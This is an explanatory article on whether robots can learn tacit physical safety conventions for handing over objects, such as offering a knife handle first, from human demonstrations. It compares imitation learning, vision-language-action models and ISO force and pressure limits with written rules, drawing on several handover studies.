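# How robots learn unspoken physical safety conventions from human demonstrations

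## Handovers, tacit conventions and learning from demonstrations

A handover is a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. It begins with the first signal of intent, such as a glance or an outstretched arm, and ends when the giver has fully let go. People follow conventions during handovers that they seldom put into words. Engineers who want robots to pass things to people in homes, hospitals and workshops increasingly train the robots on recordings of human behaviour instead of programming each movement. A robot that learns the movements this way may not learn the unspoken conventions, some of which keep people from getting hurt.

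Take a robot in a kitchen. Someone repairing a cupboard door wants a screwdriver and, once the door is back on, a kitchen knife to start on dinner. Neither request mentions how to pass the tool. A person in the robot's place would do most of the following unasked:

- hold the screwdriver by its metal shaft, and the knife by the blunt back of the blade, so that the handle is free
- keep the tip pointed away from the other person
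- look at the receiver, and reach in a way that nobody could mistake for putting the tool away
- stop where both can reach comfortably
- keep hold until the receiver has a firm grip, then let go without a tug
- lay the knife on the counter if the receiver's hands are full

### The two phases of a handover

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on handovers between people and robots and divides a handover at the moment when the receiver first touches the object. Most of the thinking happens before then, in the pre-handover phase, which includes communication, the giver's grasp and carrying the object. The giver predicts what the receiver will do with the object and therefore how the receiver will want to hold it. The giver's grasp limits the receiver's, because the receiver can hold only the part that the giver's hand leaves free. In one of the review's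 examples, someone about to tighten a screw takes the screwdriver by the handle, while someone about to pass it should take the rod. Givers plan their grasp more carefully when the receiver's next task is demanding. They usually allow for the receiver's needs when the task is cutting paper with scissors, but almost any grasp will do if the receiver only has to set the object on a table.

During the physical exchange, from first contact to full release, both people briefly hold the object. It falls if the giver lets go too early, and the two pull against each other if the giver lets go too late. Studies of human pairs, including measurements of grip force, suggest that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing. A robot giver that opens its gripper on a fixed schedule therefore takes over the timing from the receiver. Handing over a knife makes the giver's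 part harder, because a tight hold secures the knife but makes the receiver more likely to tug at something sharp.

Handing someone an object is a familiar act, but there is little evidence on how people do it. In *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage (2023) found only nine studies that measured movement or grip force as people passed objects to each other. They prefer to divide a handover into four phases (reach and grasp, transport, transfer, end of handover) rather than two, but they agree that givers adapt their actions to the receiver's intentions.

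Ortenzi and colleagues tabulated handover studies up to 2020 that used a real robot and found that the vast majority tested a single class of object, most often a bottle or something similar, followed by a box. The place of exchange was usually fixed or planned in advance, and researchers had studied the physical exchange less often than the approach. Because a bottle has no dangerous end, an experiment with bottles can measure whether a handover succeeds and how smooth it feels, but not whether the robot would have turned a knife around.

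### Conventions and mere regularities

A tacit convention is a way of acting that people expect of one another but rarely state, and they notice when someone breaks it. A regularity is only something that people tend to do. For example, Ortenzi and colleagues report that human pairs exchange objects roughly midway between them, and that human arms move so as to keep jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) low. If a giver stops ten centimetres short of the midpoint, the receiver simply reaches a little further, but someone who has a blade thrust at them will probably protest or at least flinch. People's reactions to a breach distinguish a convention from a regularity better than how often they do the thing, since they may keep to a habit more faithfully than to a rule of manners.

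The distinction between essential and optional conventions matters most when a robot that learns from recordings cannot follow them all. In a cramped kitchen, the robot may have to choose between meeting the receiver halfway and presenting the handle. A person gives up the midpoint without thinking, but the recordings contain both patterns and usually don't indicate that meeting halfway is optional.

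Passing a knife handle first is a matter of both physical safety and manners. Ortenzi and colleagues describe it as safer and also as a social convention, because a blade pointed at one's partner "can convey an erroneous intent". *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) adds comfort, since the handle is the more ergonomic end to receive. At least three reasons therefore favour the same movement, and an observer who sees only the movement cannot tell which of them motivated the giver. This matters when the reasons do not all apply, as with a blunt butter knife, where little more than manners and comfort remain. The evidence for the social claim is also open to question. In discussing the knife, Ortenzi and colleagues call the handle-first pass "socially more acceptable" but describe no experiment in which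 receivers objected to the alternative. Everyday experience makes the claim very plausible, but measurements would still be useful, particularly for less dramatic objects such as the screwdriver.

### How a robot learns by imitation

A demonstration is a recording of a task done well enough to copy. Imitation learning turns a collection of demonstrations into a policy, the learned function from what the robot senses to what it does. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. For the screwdriver it would go like this. An operator passes the screwdriver to someone a few hundred times, using the robot's arm. Many times a second the system stores an observation (camera images, the angles of the arm's joints) and the action that the operator took at that instant (the next small movement of arm and gripper). Engineers label each episode with its task. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters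 until the policy assigns high probability to the actions that the operator chose. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ the recent history of observations, $g$ the task, $a$ the demonstrated action and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ the probability the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives that action. Minimising the negative logarithm is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions. The loss is 0.69 for an action the policy gave probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one it gave probability 0.01.

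The policy that scores best reproduces the demonstrators' frequencies. If nine givers in ten offered the handle and one offered the blade, in situations that looked alike to the cameras, that policy offers the handle with probability 0.9 and the blade with probability 0.1. The formula also has no term for harm, so a blade-first pass counts as one more example, the same as a slightly crooked reach.

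Simpler versions of the method predict a single action instead of a distribution, and they tend to average the demonstrated actions. Gao and colleagues point out that when some people grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim, the average of the two can fail to be a grasp at all. On an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, a method that could represent several alternatives succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ordinary regression. Most recent systems can keep alternatives separate, though they may still switch between them halfway through a movement.

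It also matters a great deal whether the recording shows a robot or a person. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely and the system logs the commands. Video of people is far more plentiful, but it contains no robot commands.

| Recording | What it holds | What a handover would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Film of people | Images and timing: which end the giver offered, when the hands met | Robot actions, which engineers must infer; grip and contact forces |
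| Tracked hands or a handheld gripper | The measured path of the hand or tool, sometimes force | A mapping from that path to the robot's own body |
| Teleoperation | Observations together with the commands sent to that robot | Anything the controls kept the operator from doing; forces, unless the robot has sensors for them |

Film is better for learning which end of an object people offer, while teleoperation is better for learning how a particular robot arm can offer it. People on film pass things as they ordinarily do, with five fingers and full attention to the other person. A teleoperator works through a gripper, often with two fingers, and may pick up a knife in whatever way the gripper allows.

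### Why errors grow

A cloned policy's own actions can lead it into situations that are missing from the demonstrations it was trained on. For example, if the gripper closes two centimetres too high on the screwdriver's shaft, the camera image differs slightly from every image in the training data. The policy's next action is then less reliable and takes the arm into an even less familiar situation.

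Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the expected loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length, as summarised in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026). Suppose the policy errs with a small probability ε at each of T steps and, in the worst case, a single error spoils that step and every later one. An error at the first step then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each by ε and adding them gives a bound of about εT²/2. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps (two seconds of movement at 50 commands a second), that is about 50 spoiled steps, whereas a policy that recovered at once from each error would spoil one on average. Continuous movement can be worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points to evidence that errors there can grow exponentially,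 and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this.

One common remedy for drift is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short run of future actions at once. The policy makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift, although *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy can get the same protection by predicting actions from past states, without deciding less often. With both methods, the robot acts on slightly outdated information. That is tolerable when it folds a towel, but in a handover the receiver sets the timing and can grip the knife or pull away from it in the middle of a chunk.

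The standard alternative is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the robot runs the learned policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy actually reached, and the policy is retrained with these examples added to the data. This addresses the cause of the problem, but the half-trained robot has to make mistakes first, which could injure a person waiting to be handed a knife.

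Variety in the original demonstrations helps too. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied robots with a separate safety filter that corrects their movements whenever a collision is likely. These corrections push the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it fails at the task. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations the same but spread them over several paths to the goal instead of one, which raised the rate of safe completion from 0% for ordinary policies to as much as 90%. The obstacles were objects, so the result applies to collisions, not manners. They also caution that imitation reproduces only the behaviour represented in the data, and that even a well-trained policy cannot guarantee safe execution.

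### Vision-language-action models

Most current work on general-purpose robots uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data, mostly by imitation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the development of VLAs from RT-2, which introduced the term in 2023, to systems that typically have three to seven billion parameters. The training datasets have grown quickly. The model π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot recordings in 2024, and a recent version of NVIDIA's GR00T added 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) cites a July 2026 model from Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories.

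The results are strong but uneven. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a model that carries out tasks absent from its training data, such as operating unfamiliar kitchen appliances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) presented a model that controls an entire humanoid, along with a companion model that can stop the robot if someone comes too close. This precaution is sensible but harder to apply in a handover, where the receiver has to come close. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. The trials show how much such recordings can improve a robot's competence, but not whether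 they improve its conduct towards people.

The evidence so far shows only modest benefits from a VLA's web training, even though the web is full of advice about knives. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of the model π0.5, web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. They also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene.

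### Four views and where they part

Researchers have proposed four sources from which a robot could get its conventions:

- **Written rules.** Engineers should state the conventions as explicit constraints, which then hold whether or not a demonstrator ever met the situation.
- **Demonstrations.** Enough varied recordings already carry the conventions, including those that nobody would think to write down.
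- **Inferred reasons.** The robot should work out from behaviour what people were trying to achieve and what they were avoiding, so that it can act sensibly where there is nothing to copy.
- **Language models.** People have written at length about handles, blades and hot cups, and a model trained on that text can supply the convention when the robot needs it.

Researchers disagree on four questions. Do people's handovers show which end of an object to offer, or do they pass on careless habits as well? Can recordings show when to let go, when cameras don't measure force? Does copying people make a robot's movements legible, so that an observer can tell early what it is about to do, even though its arm is not built like a human one? Can a robot learn what must never happen from demonstrations that include no accidents?

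## The view that safety conventions should be written down as rules

Some engineers would study how people pass things, work out the rules and program the robot to follow them. An inspector can read a written rule such as "never point a blade at the receiver" before the robot moves, a tester can try it with a hundred knives and count the breaches, and a regulator can make it a condition of sale. The rule also covers a chisel that was never used in a demonstration, provided the robot recognises that a chisel has a blade. If the rule is wrong, an engineer can change it directly. Correcting a cloned policy usually means collecting new demonstrations and retraining, which may change other behaviour too.

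A rule can also be stricter than the behaviour it came from. A policy cloned from demonstrations copies the occasional blade-first handover, but an engineer who watched the same people would simply write "offer the handle".

### From seven studies to a procedure

In *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2013) tried to write down the whole procedure people follow when handing over an object. They drew on seven studies, two of human pairs and five of people with real or simulated robots.

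In the first study, five pairs of strangers passed ten household objects to each other in a room furnished as a kitchen. Givers carried the objects in both hands 66% of the time, although none was heavy, and then freed one hand to reach out as they arrived. If the receiver was reading a magazine, the giver waited until they were close to the receiver before reaching.

In the second study, 27 pairs put away groceries and packed a picnic basket. The researchers noted where each person stood and looked, ten times a second, and used the data to build a decision tree (a series of simple tests) that predicted when a giver would reach out. A handover was likely when four conditions held:

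- in the previous three seconds, the giver's hand had not received anything and neither person had put an object down for the other to pick up
- the giver was holding an object and not facing away from the receiver
- the giver had turned towards the receiver, who was looking in the giver's direction
- the giver was looking at the object or at the receiver

When all four held, the probability of a handover following was 89%. On separate test recordings, the tree correctly predicted 82% of the reaches. People therefore often agree on a handover before anyone's hand moves, sometimes while still 3.5 metres apart. They don't need to make eye contact if they are attending to the same thing.

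Strabala and colleagues concluded that the two people have to settle *what* (that a handover will happen, and with which object), *when* and *where*, which includes how each of them will hold the object. When someone fetches a glass of water for a patient, the request settles what, an exchange of looks settles when, and the reach settles where. The order can vary. A person handing out flyers reaches first and learns only afterwards whether the passer-by wants one. For a robot giver, the researchers recommend roughly this procedure:

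1. Carry the object in a posture that looks clearly different from offering it.
2. Near the person, check whether they are looking at the robot and have their hands free.
3. At a good moment, reach out towards the person's torso.
4. If the person reaches first, reach out in response.
5. If no good moment comes, stand nearby and reach out anyway.

Because the steps are explicit, researchers can test them one at a time. In a test of the first step, 24 participants took drinks from a robot called HERB. When its carrying posture looked too much like its offering posture, people tried to take the drink too early. A clear contrast between the two postures shortened their wait.

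Another study compared a programmed rule with demonstrations. The rule chose the position that gave the receiver the most ways to take the object, while the alternative used the median of positions that people had set up on a simulated robot. Ten participants tried both and preferred the demonstrated positions in 62% of comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But they had to step forward, bend or stretch fully 36 times with the demonstrated positions, compared with 27 times with the programmed ones. The demonstrators seem to have chosen positions that looked right, even where the programmed ones were easier to reach.

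The procedure leaves out much of what makes a handover safe. It ends with the robot reaching out and has no step for letting go. The first study included no knives, and the researchers tested the procedure on only one robot, in laboratories in the United States. Whoever writes the rules must also decide which habits should become rules. In the first study, givers turned the newspaper, book, cup or pot to suit the receiver in only 30% of the handovers of those objects.

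### What safety standards require

Factories already have written safety rules for robots. The main ones are in ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025 after nearly eight years of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Its second part, which covers complete applications, now includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people (ISO, 2025, introduction). Two of its methods matter most for handovers.

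Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. The safe distance depends on how far the person could move while the robot brakes. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses a top speed of 1.6 metres per second for any part of the body. If a robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could travel 48 centimetres in that time. The method works well for a robot that stacks boxes but rules out a direct handover.

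Power and force limiting allows contact as long as force and pressure stay below the limits for each body part. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace many of these limits to a University of Mainz study that measured when pressure became painful at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Those tests used slow, sustained contact. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later calculated limits from tests of both impacts and pinching on over 100 people. Limits based on healthy adults may not suit a child or a frail patient.

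The 2025 standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes whatever the robot is holding. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group on industrial robots, raised the same issue about the earlier specification in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether it is acceptable for even a weak, force-limited robot to work beside people while handling a knife.

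These rules do not cover the robot in the kitchen. According to ISO's (2025) summary of its scope, the standard excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and healthcare. It can apply to the arms of a humanoid working in a factory, but it does not cover the hazards that come from a robot's mobility.

### How fast a robot may approach a hand

Power and force limiting turns a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. They treat a collision as two masses joined by a spring. A robot with effective mass $m_R$ hits a body part with effective mass $m_H$ at relative speed $v$, and the flesh compresses like a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together. Conservation of momentum gives their shared speed, and the spring holds the kinetic energy that they have lost:

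$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here $F$ is the peak force and $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. Setting $F$ to the highest permitted force and solving for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the specification's force limit as 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that, and the stiffness as 75,000 newtons per metre. The specification lets engineers estimate a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) puts the moving mass of one KUKA arm at about 20 kg, so its effective mass is about 10 kg if the load is negligible.

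If the hand is free to move and has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the reduced mass is 0.57 kg and the permitted speed is 1.36 metres per second, roughly walking pace. If the hand is resting against a counter, it cannot recoil, so engineers treat it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass rises to 10 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.32 metres per second. With a heavier arm, whose moving parts weigh 30 kg, the permitted speeds are 1.35 metres per second for the free hand and 0.26 for the trapped one. The weight of the arm therefore has little effect on the permitted speed unless the hand is trapped.

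These results depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's mass. Thumm and colleagues cite work by Kirschner and others showing that the half-mass rule is wrong, because the effective mass in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. They also criticise a simpler provision that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

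### Why a blade needs a different rule

The force limit is the same whatever the shape of the object that hits the hand. A force of 280 newtons produces a pressure of 2.8 megapascals when spread over one square centimetre, but 280 megapascals on a tip of one square millimetre. The specification therefore limits pressure as well. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, treats a robot as failing if it exceeds either limit.

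To apply the pressure limit, engineers replace the force in the formula with pressure multiplied by contact area. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) does this for a blow to the chest, using a limit of 2.4 megapascals and a contact area of one square centimetre, and calculates a permitted speed of 0.50 metres per second. With a contact area of one square millimetre, the permitted speed drops to 5 millimetres per second. At that speed a robot would take more than three minutes to move a knife one metre, and the permitted speed for a sharp knife would be lower still, because its tip is much smaller than a square millimetre.

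Even the pressure limit may not prevent cuts. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests by Kirschner and others in which sharp or edged objects damaged skin at loads within the ISO limits when the body part was clamped in place. When the body part was free to move, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. Haddadin and colleagues had earlier proposed using a database of injuries to set the robot's speed directly, based on the mass behind the blow.

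Thumm and colleagues built a controller that accounts for both shape and clamping. It calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next few moments and checks whether the robot could trap part of the body. If contact is possible, it slows the robot until its kinetic energy is below the injury threshold for that body part and shape. The guarantee holds only if the system can track the person's position to within a known error.

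To protect the eyes and throat, DGUV recommends the simpler precaution of turning blade edges away from the operator while the robot moves. This puts a tacit convention into written guidance for engineers.

Surgical teams have gone further and changed the handover. By custom, a nurse places the scalpel directly in the surgeon's hand. In hands-free passing, the nurse lays it in a tray or marked area, the neutral zone, and the surgeon picks it up. Two people never hold the blade at the same time, although the surgeon may have to look away from the patient to find it. A robot could do the same by laying the knife on the counter and backing away. It would then not need to judge the receiver's grip and could rely on speed and separation monitoring throughout.

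### Rules about timing

Engineers can also write rules about the order and timing of a handover. Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. Its main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), and either can have a time limit. For example, their rule for letting go is

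$$\square\big(\text{object shared} \Rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,t_8]}\ \text{gripper open}\big)$$

Whenever the person and the robot are both holding the object, the robot must open its gripper within $t_8$ seconds, a limit the user chooses. With a force sensor, the system treats the object as shared when the robot's share of the weight is between two thresholds. Without one, it checks whether the hand and the gripper are both closed on the object. If the thresholds are badly chosen, the robot can follow the rule and still drop the object.

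The software turns these rules into movements by solving an optimisation problem. Five times a second in the simulations, it predicts where the person's hand is going, searches for a sequence of movements that satisfies every rule, and carries out the first movement. If no sequence satisfies the rules, the robot stops.

The researchers also used the rules to find out which time limits were realistic. They took recordings of people giving objects and calculated how often a simulated robot receiver could reach the giver's hand in time:

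| Robot's top speed | Time allowed | Reaches the robot could complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 14.3% |
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 91.4% |
| 1 m/s | 3 s | 100% |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 2.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 s | 82.9% |
| 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 97.1% |

Halving the top speed makes a two-second reach almost impossible, so a limit on contact speed also limits how smooth a handover can be. Explicit rules let a designer see this conflict before building anything. However, the results come from simulations of the reach alone, and the timing guarantees hold only while the person's behaviour allows the robot to meet them.

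The numbers in such rules can come from human behaviour. Parag Khanna and colleagues at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, took this data-driven approach in *Hand It to Me Formally!* (2024). In *Specification and Control of Human-Robot Handovers using Constraint-Based Programming*, Vochten, Vanroye and colleagues write the desired behaviour in each phase of a handover as constraints, which can leave unimportant details open. For instance, a robot reaching for a round bottle can approach it from any side.

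### Can a list of rules ever be complete?

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to its own standard that it is "not possible to provide a list of all significant hazards". A rule based on size or weight would misjudge both loads in one of ISO's examples, a small hot metal bolt that can hurt someone and a large box of paper tissues that cannot.

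Defenders of written rules reply that a standard can require a method for finding hazards instead of listing them all. Someone has to assess the risks of each application before the robot starts work. DGUV asks assessors to consider, for example, that a worker might lean over the robot or grab at a falling part. It also recommends inspecting the robot about once a year and measuring again after the program changes. When an assessor finds a new hazard, engineers can add a rule for it.

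This reply is convincing for a factory cell, where the assessor knows which parts the robot will handle and who will stand beside it. But a home robot may encounter a new object every hour, with no assessor present. Its behaviour may also change whenever its developer retrains it, so yearly inspections seem too infrequent.

Another reply is to give the robot a safe default for anything the rules do not cover. The usual default is to stop, but this can be wrong when the receiver has already taken half the weight of a hot pan. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot could meet the safety requirements trivially by staying switched off. Treating every unfamiliar object as sharp would be more useful and would protect people from an unfamiliar knife, but under the pressure limit the robot would also take several minutes to hand someone an unfamiliar spoon. To do better, the robot has to recognise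 which objects are dangerous, and engineers cannot write a separate rule for every object in a kitchen drawer.

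## The view that demonstrations already carry the conventions

A person can pass a guest any object from a kitchen drawer without trouble, even if they could never write a rule for each one. Supporters of imitation learning base their case on the fact that people can do this without being able to explain how. They argue that if people follow the conventions whenever they hand something over, recordings of enough handovers, with enough different people and objects, will contain those conventions. A robot trained on the recordings should then learn the conventions without anyone naming them.

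Generalist, a company that trains large robot models, argues for this view most forcefully. It borrows the term "tacit knowledge" from Michael Polanyi, who used it in 1966 for what people know only by doing, such as how to ride a bicycle. People nudge a tightly packed book sideways to make room for their fingers, or briefly set down something heavy to get a better grip, and hardly notice doing it. Generalist calls this competence "difficult to describe, impossible to program". If that is right, a written rule captures only the part of a convention that an engineer noticed.

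### An early test with sliders

Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues published an early test of this view in 2011, in *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*. It was the comparison of programmed and demonstrated positions that Strabala and colleagues drew on. Cakmak's team observed that people hand things over every day but cannot easily identify how they do it, so they asked people for examples instead of rules.

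Ten people posed a simulated version of the robot HERB on a screen. Six sliders set the position and rotation of the object, one set the robot's distance from the receiver, and one set its grip. Each person made four good and four bad poses for a plate, a notebook, a bottle, a shaker and a mug, which gave 200 good and 200 bad examples in all. The robot then scored any new pose $C$ with a value function:

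$$f(C) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S_{\text{good}}|}\sum_{C_j \in S_{\text{good}}} d(C, C_j)}{\frac{1}{|S_{\text{bad}}|}\sum_{C_i \in S_{\text{bad}}} d(C, C_i)}$$

Here $S_{\text{good}}$ and $S_{\text{bad}}$ are the two sets of examples, and $d$ measures how similar two poses are, from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. A pose with an average similarity of 0.8 to the good examples and 0.4 to the bad ones scores 2. If its average similarity to the bad examples were also 0.8, it would score 1.

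Without the bad examples, those two poses would tie. Ordinary recordings lack them, because people film themselves passing a knife properly and don't also act out and label the wrong ways. The experiment therefore gave the robot more help than imitation learning usually does. The participants also judged how a robot should hold things, which may differ from how they would hold them.

Ten other people then took each object from the real robot twice, once in the learned pose and once in a pose planned from a model of the human body. They compared the two on four questions:

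| Question | Chose the learned pose | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which did you prefer? | 62% | .09 |
| Which looked more natural? | 64% | .05 |
| Which was easier to take? | 54% | .57 |
| Which was more appropriate? | 62% | .09 |

Only the result for naturalness reached the usual significance threshold of .05, and the test was too lenient because it treated 50 answers as independent although each person gave five. The planned poses remained easier to reach.

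The mug is the best evidence for learning from examples. The planner presented it upside down with the handle towards the receiver, because a person could grip it comfortably that way. Some participants twisted their hands to turn it upright as they took it. Eight of the ten preferred the learned pose, and six said it put the handle in the right place, although nobody had written a rule about handles. But none of the five objects was sharp or hot, so the experiment tested comfort and manners more than safety.

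Examples can also help engineers find rules that nobody had thought to state. Cakmak and colleagues looked for patterns in which poses people preferred. When shown pairs of poses, people chose the one with the object in its everyday orientation 84% of the time, and the one with the robot's arm extended 92% of the time. The researchers recommended that future planners take these preferences into account, along with the position of handles.

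### Learning from pairs of people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, used recordings of 1,000 real handovers instead of sliders. In each handover, one person gave an object to another who was walking. Their robot compares the receiver's path so far with every recorded receiver's path, selects the closest matches and blends the givers' movements from those handovers, giving more weight to the better matches.

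On recordings held back for testing, the predicted position of the giver's hand was off by about 55 millimetres, compared with 152 for simple behaviour cloning and 68 for a policy with action chunking. When the receiver wandered or paused on the way, the error rose only to 62 millimetres.

Eight people then tried the robot. They rated its handovers 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, against 3.1 for a robot that waited for them to enter a fixed area, and the average time fell from 6.9 to 3.2 seconds. This shows that people like a robot that adapts to their walking, but because the other robot did not adapt at all, we can't tell whether learning from people works better than a good programmed rule for adapting.

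The recordings supplied only the path of the hand. The gripper stayed horizontal throughout, so the robot could not have learned to turn an object around. The arm's stiffness and the pull needed to open the gripper came from preference learning, in which people try different settings and say which they like better. After 20 rounds the researchers fixed the settings, and participants preferred them to random ones in 29 of 40 comparisons.

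### Helping without instructions

A harder test is whether a robot can tell from the scene that someone needs a tool. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of several assembly tasks. One person sat at a table assembling the parts while another steered the robot. In one task, the person attaches the seat and back of a miniature chair in either order, and the robot must see which part they have started on and pass the matching screwdriver and bolts.

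The trained model completed all ten trials of this task. A model without general robot pretraining completed only half, because it had learned just one of the two orders. In a longer task, assembling a radio with ten handovers of tools and parts, all 16 participants finished with the robot's help. A few hours of demonstrations replaced the considerable engineering needed to program a module for recognising what the person intended.

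But the robot sometimes offered a tool before the person had held out a hand, and Xu and colleagues traced this to action chunking. Their policy learned to predict 16 actions at a time, or 1.6 seconds of the demonstration. A chunk that begins half a second before the receiver's hand comes out contains half a second of waiting and then 1.1 seconds of reaching, but the image paired with it shows someone who is not ready. The policy learns from such pairs to reach towards a person who is still busy. The researchers call this action leakage.

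To measure it, the researchers left the robot holding an object beside an idle person for five minutes. When the robot carried out all 16 actions before looking again, it made an average of 2.8 unwanted handovers. The researchers then added a correction that favours movements ending near the places where the robot had waited in the demonstrations, and the unwanted handovers stopped. The demonstrators had already waited properly, so more considerate demonstrations would not have solved the problem.

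The correction allowed the robot to follow longer chunks, which most participants found smoother and faster. However, the robot also bumped people's hands eight times across the 16 participants, compared with once for a version that looked again after every four actions, though nobody was hurt.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much data the conventions need. After 20 demonstrations of the radio task, the model handled objects without error, but it needed up to 60 before its handovers became reliable. Xu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included no collaboration with people. They ran only five trials at each amount of data, but the result suggests that learning to handle objects does not by itself teach a model to work with people.

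### The argument from scale

Developers of large robot models expect more data to close such gaps. They often compare robots with language models, which learned a good deal of common sense from text that wasn't written to teach it. Video of people at work is the most plentiful physical equivalent. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA's November release comes from a million-hour collection, with head and hand positions tracked throughout but no record of touch or joint forces.

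To measure what such data contributes, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video, using estimates of wrist and finger movements. As they increased the data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, each doubling reduced the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, an almost perfect log-linear relationship. Models with lower error also performed better on a real robot. A further 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded in matching scenes, helped the model apply what it had learned to the robot's body.

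Generalist pretrained *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026, on half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, with no robot data. After about an hour of robot data for each task, the model succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor.

Two results come closer to showing that robots can learn conventions, and not only physical skills, from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes a robot that had learned from robot data to put eggs into cartons, but only videos of people showed eggs being sorted into different cartons by colour. Adding the human videos roughly doubled performance across four tasks of this kind. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues report in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the videos helped only after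 pretraining on a large and varied enough set of robot data. A robot can therefore learn an arrangement it has only seen people follow, provided it already has enough experience of its own.

The other result involves behaviour that nobody requested. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by Generalist in August 2026, describes models that learned to put a block in a bowl from a few minutes of data. Some of them also sorted blocks by colour. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, a model removed it, put the block in and sometimes replaced the paper. People rarely ask for small courtesies like putting the cover back, but doing so could equally be a nuisance. When Generalist announced GEN-1, it had already acknowledged that unplanned behaviour can be a liability and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do.

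Zheng and colleagues did not test their robot on passing anything to a person, and none of the six tasks that Generalist used to show GEN-1's reliability involved this either. The scaling law is also a poor guide to rare conventions. If 100,000 hours of video included 1,000 two-second knife handovers, the handovers would make up one part in 180,000 of the data, and a model could get every one of them wrong with hardly any effect on its average error.

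### Which conventions should transfer

The case for copying is strongest for conventions that people follow often and in much the same way, in response to something the robot can also sense. Demonstrations from varied settings help the robot distinguish the convention from incidental features of the surroundings. If every recording comes from one kitchen, the handle of a tool being handed over may always point towards both the receiver and the window, and the robot cannot tell which of them matters. Across a hundred kitchens, the window's position varies, but the handle still points towards the receiver.

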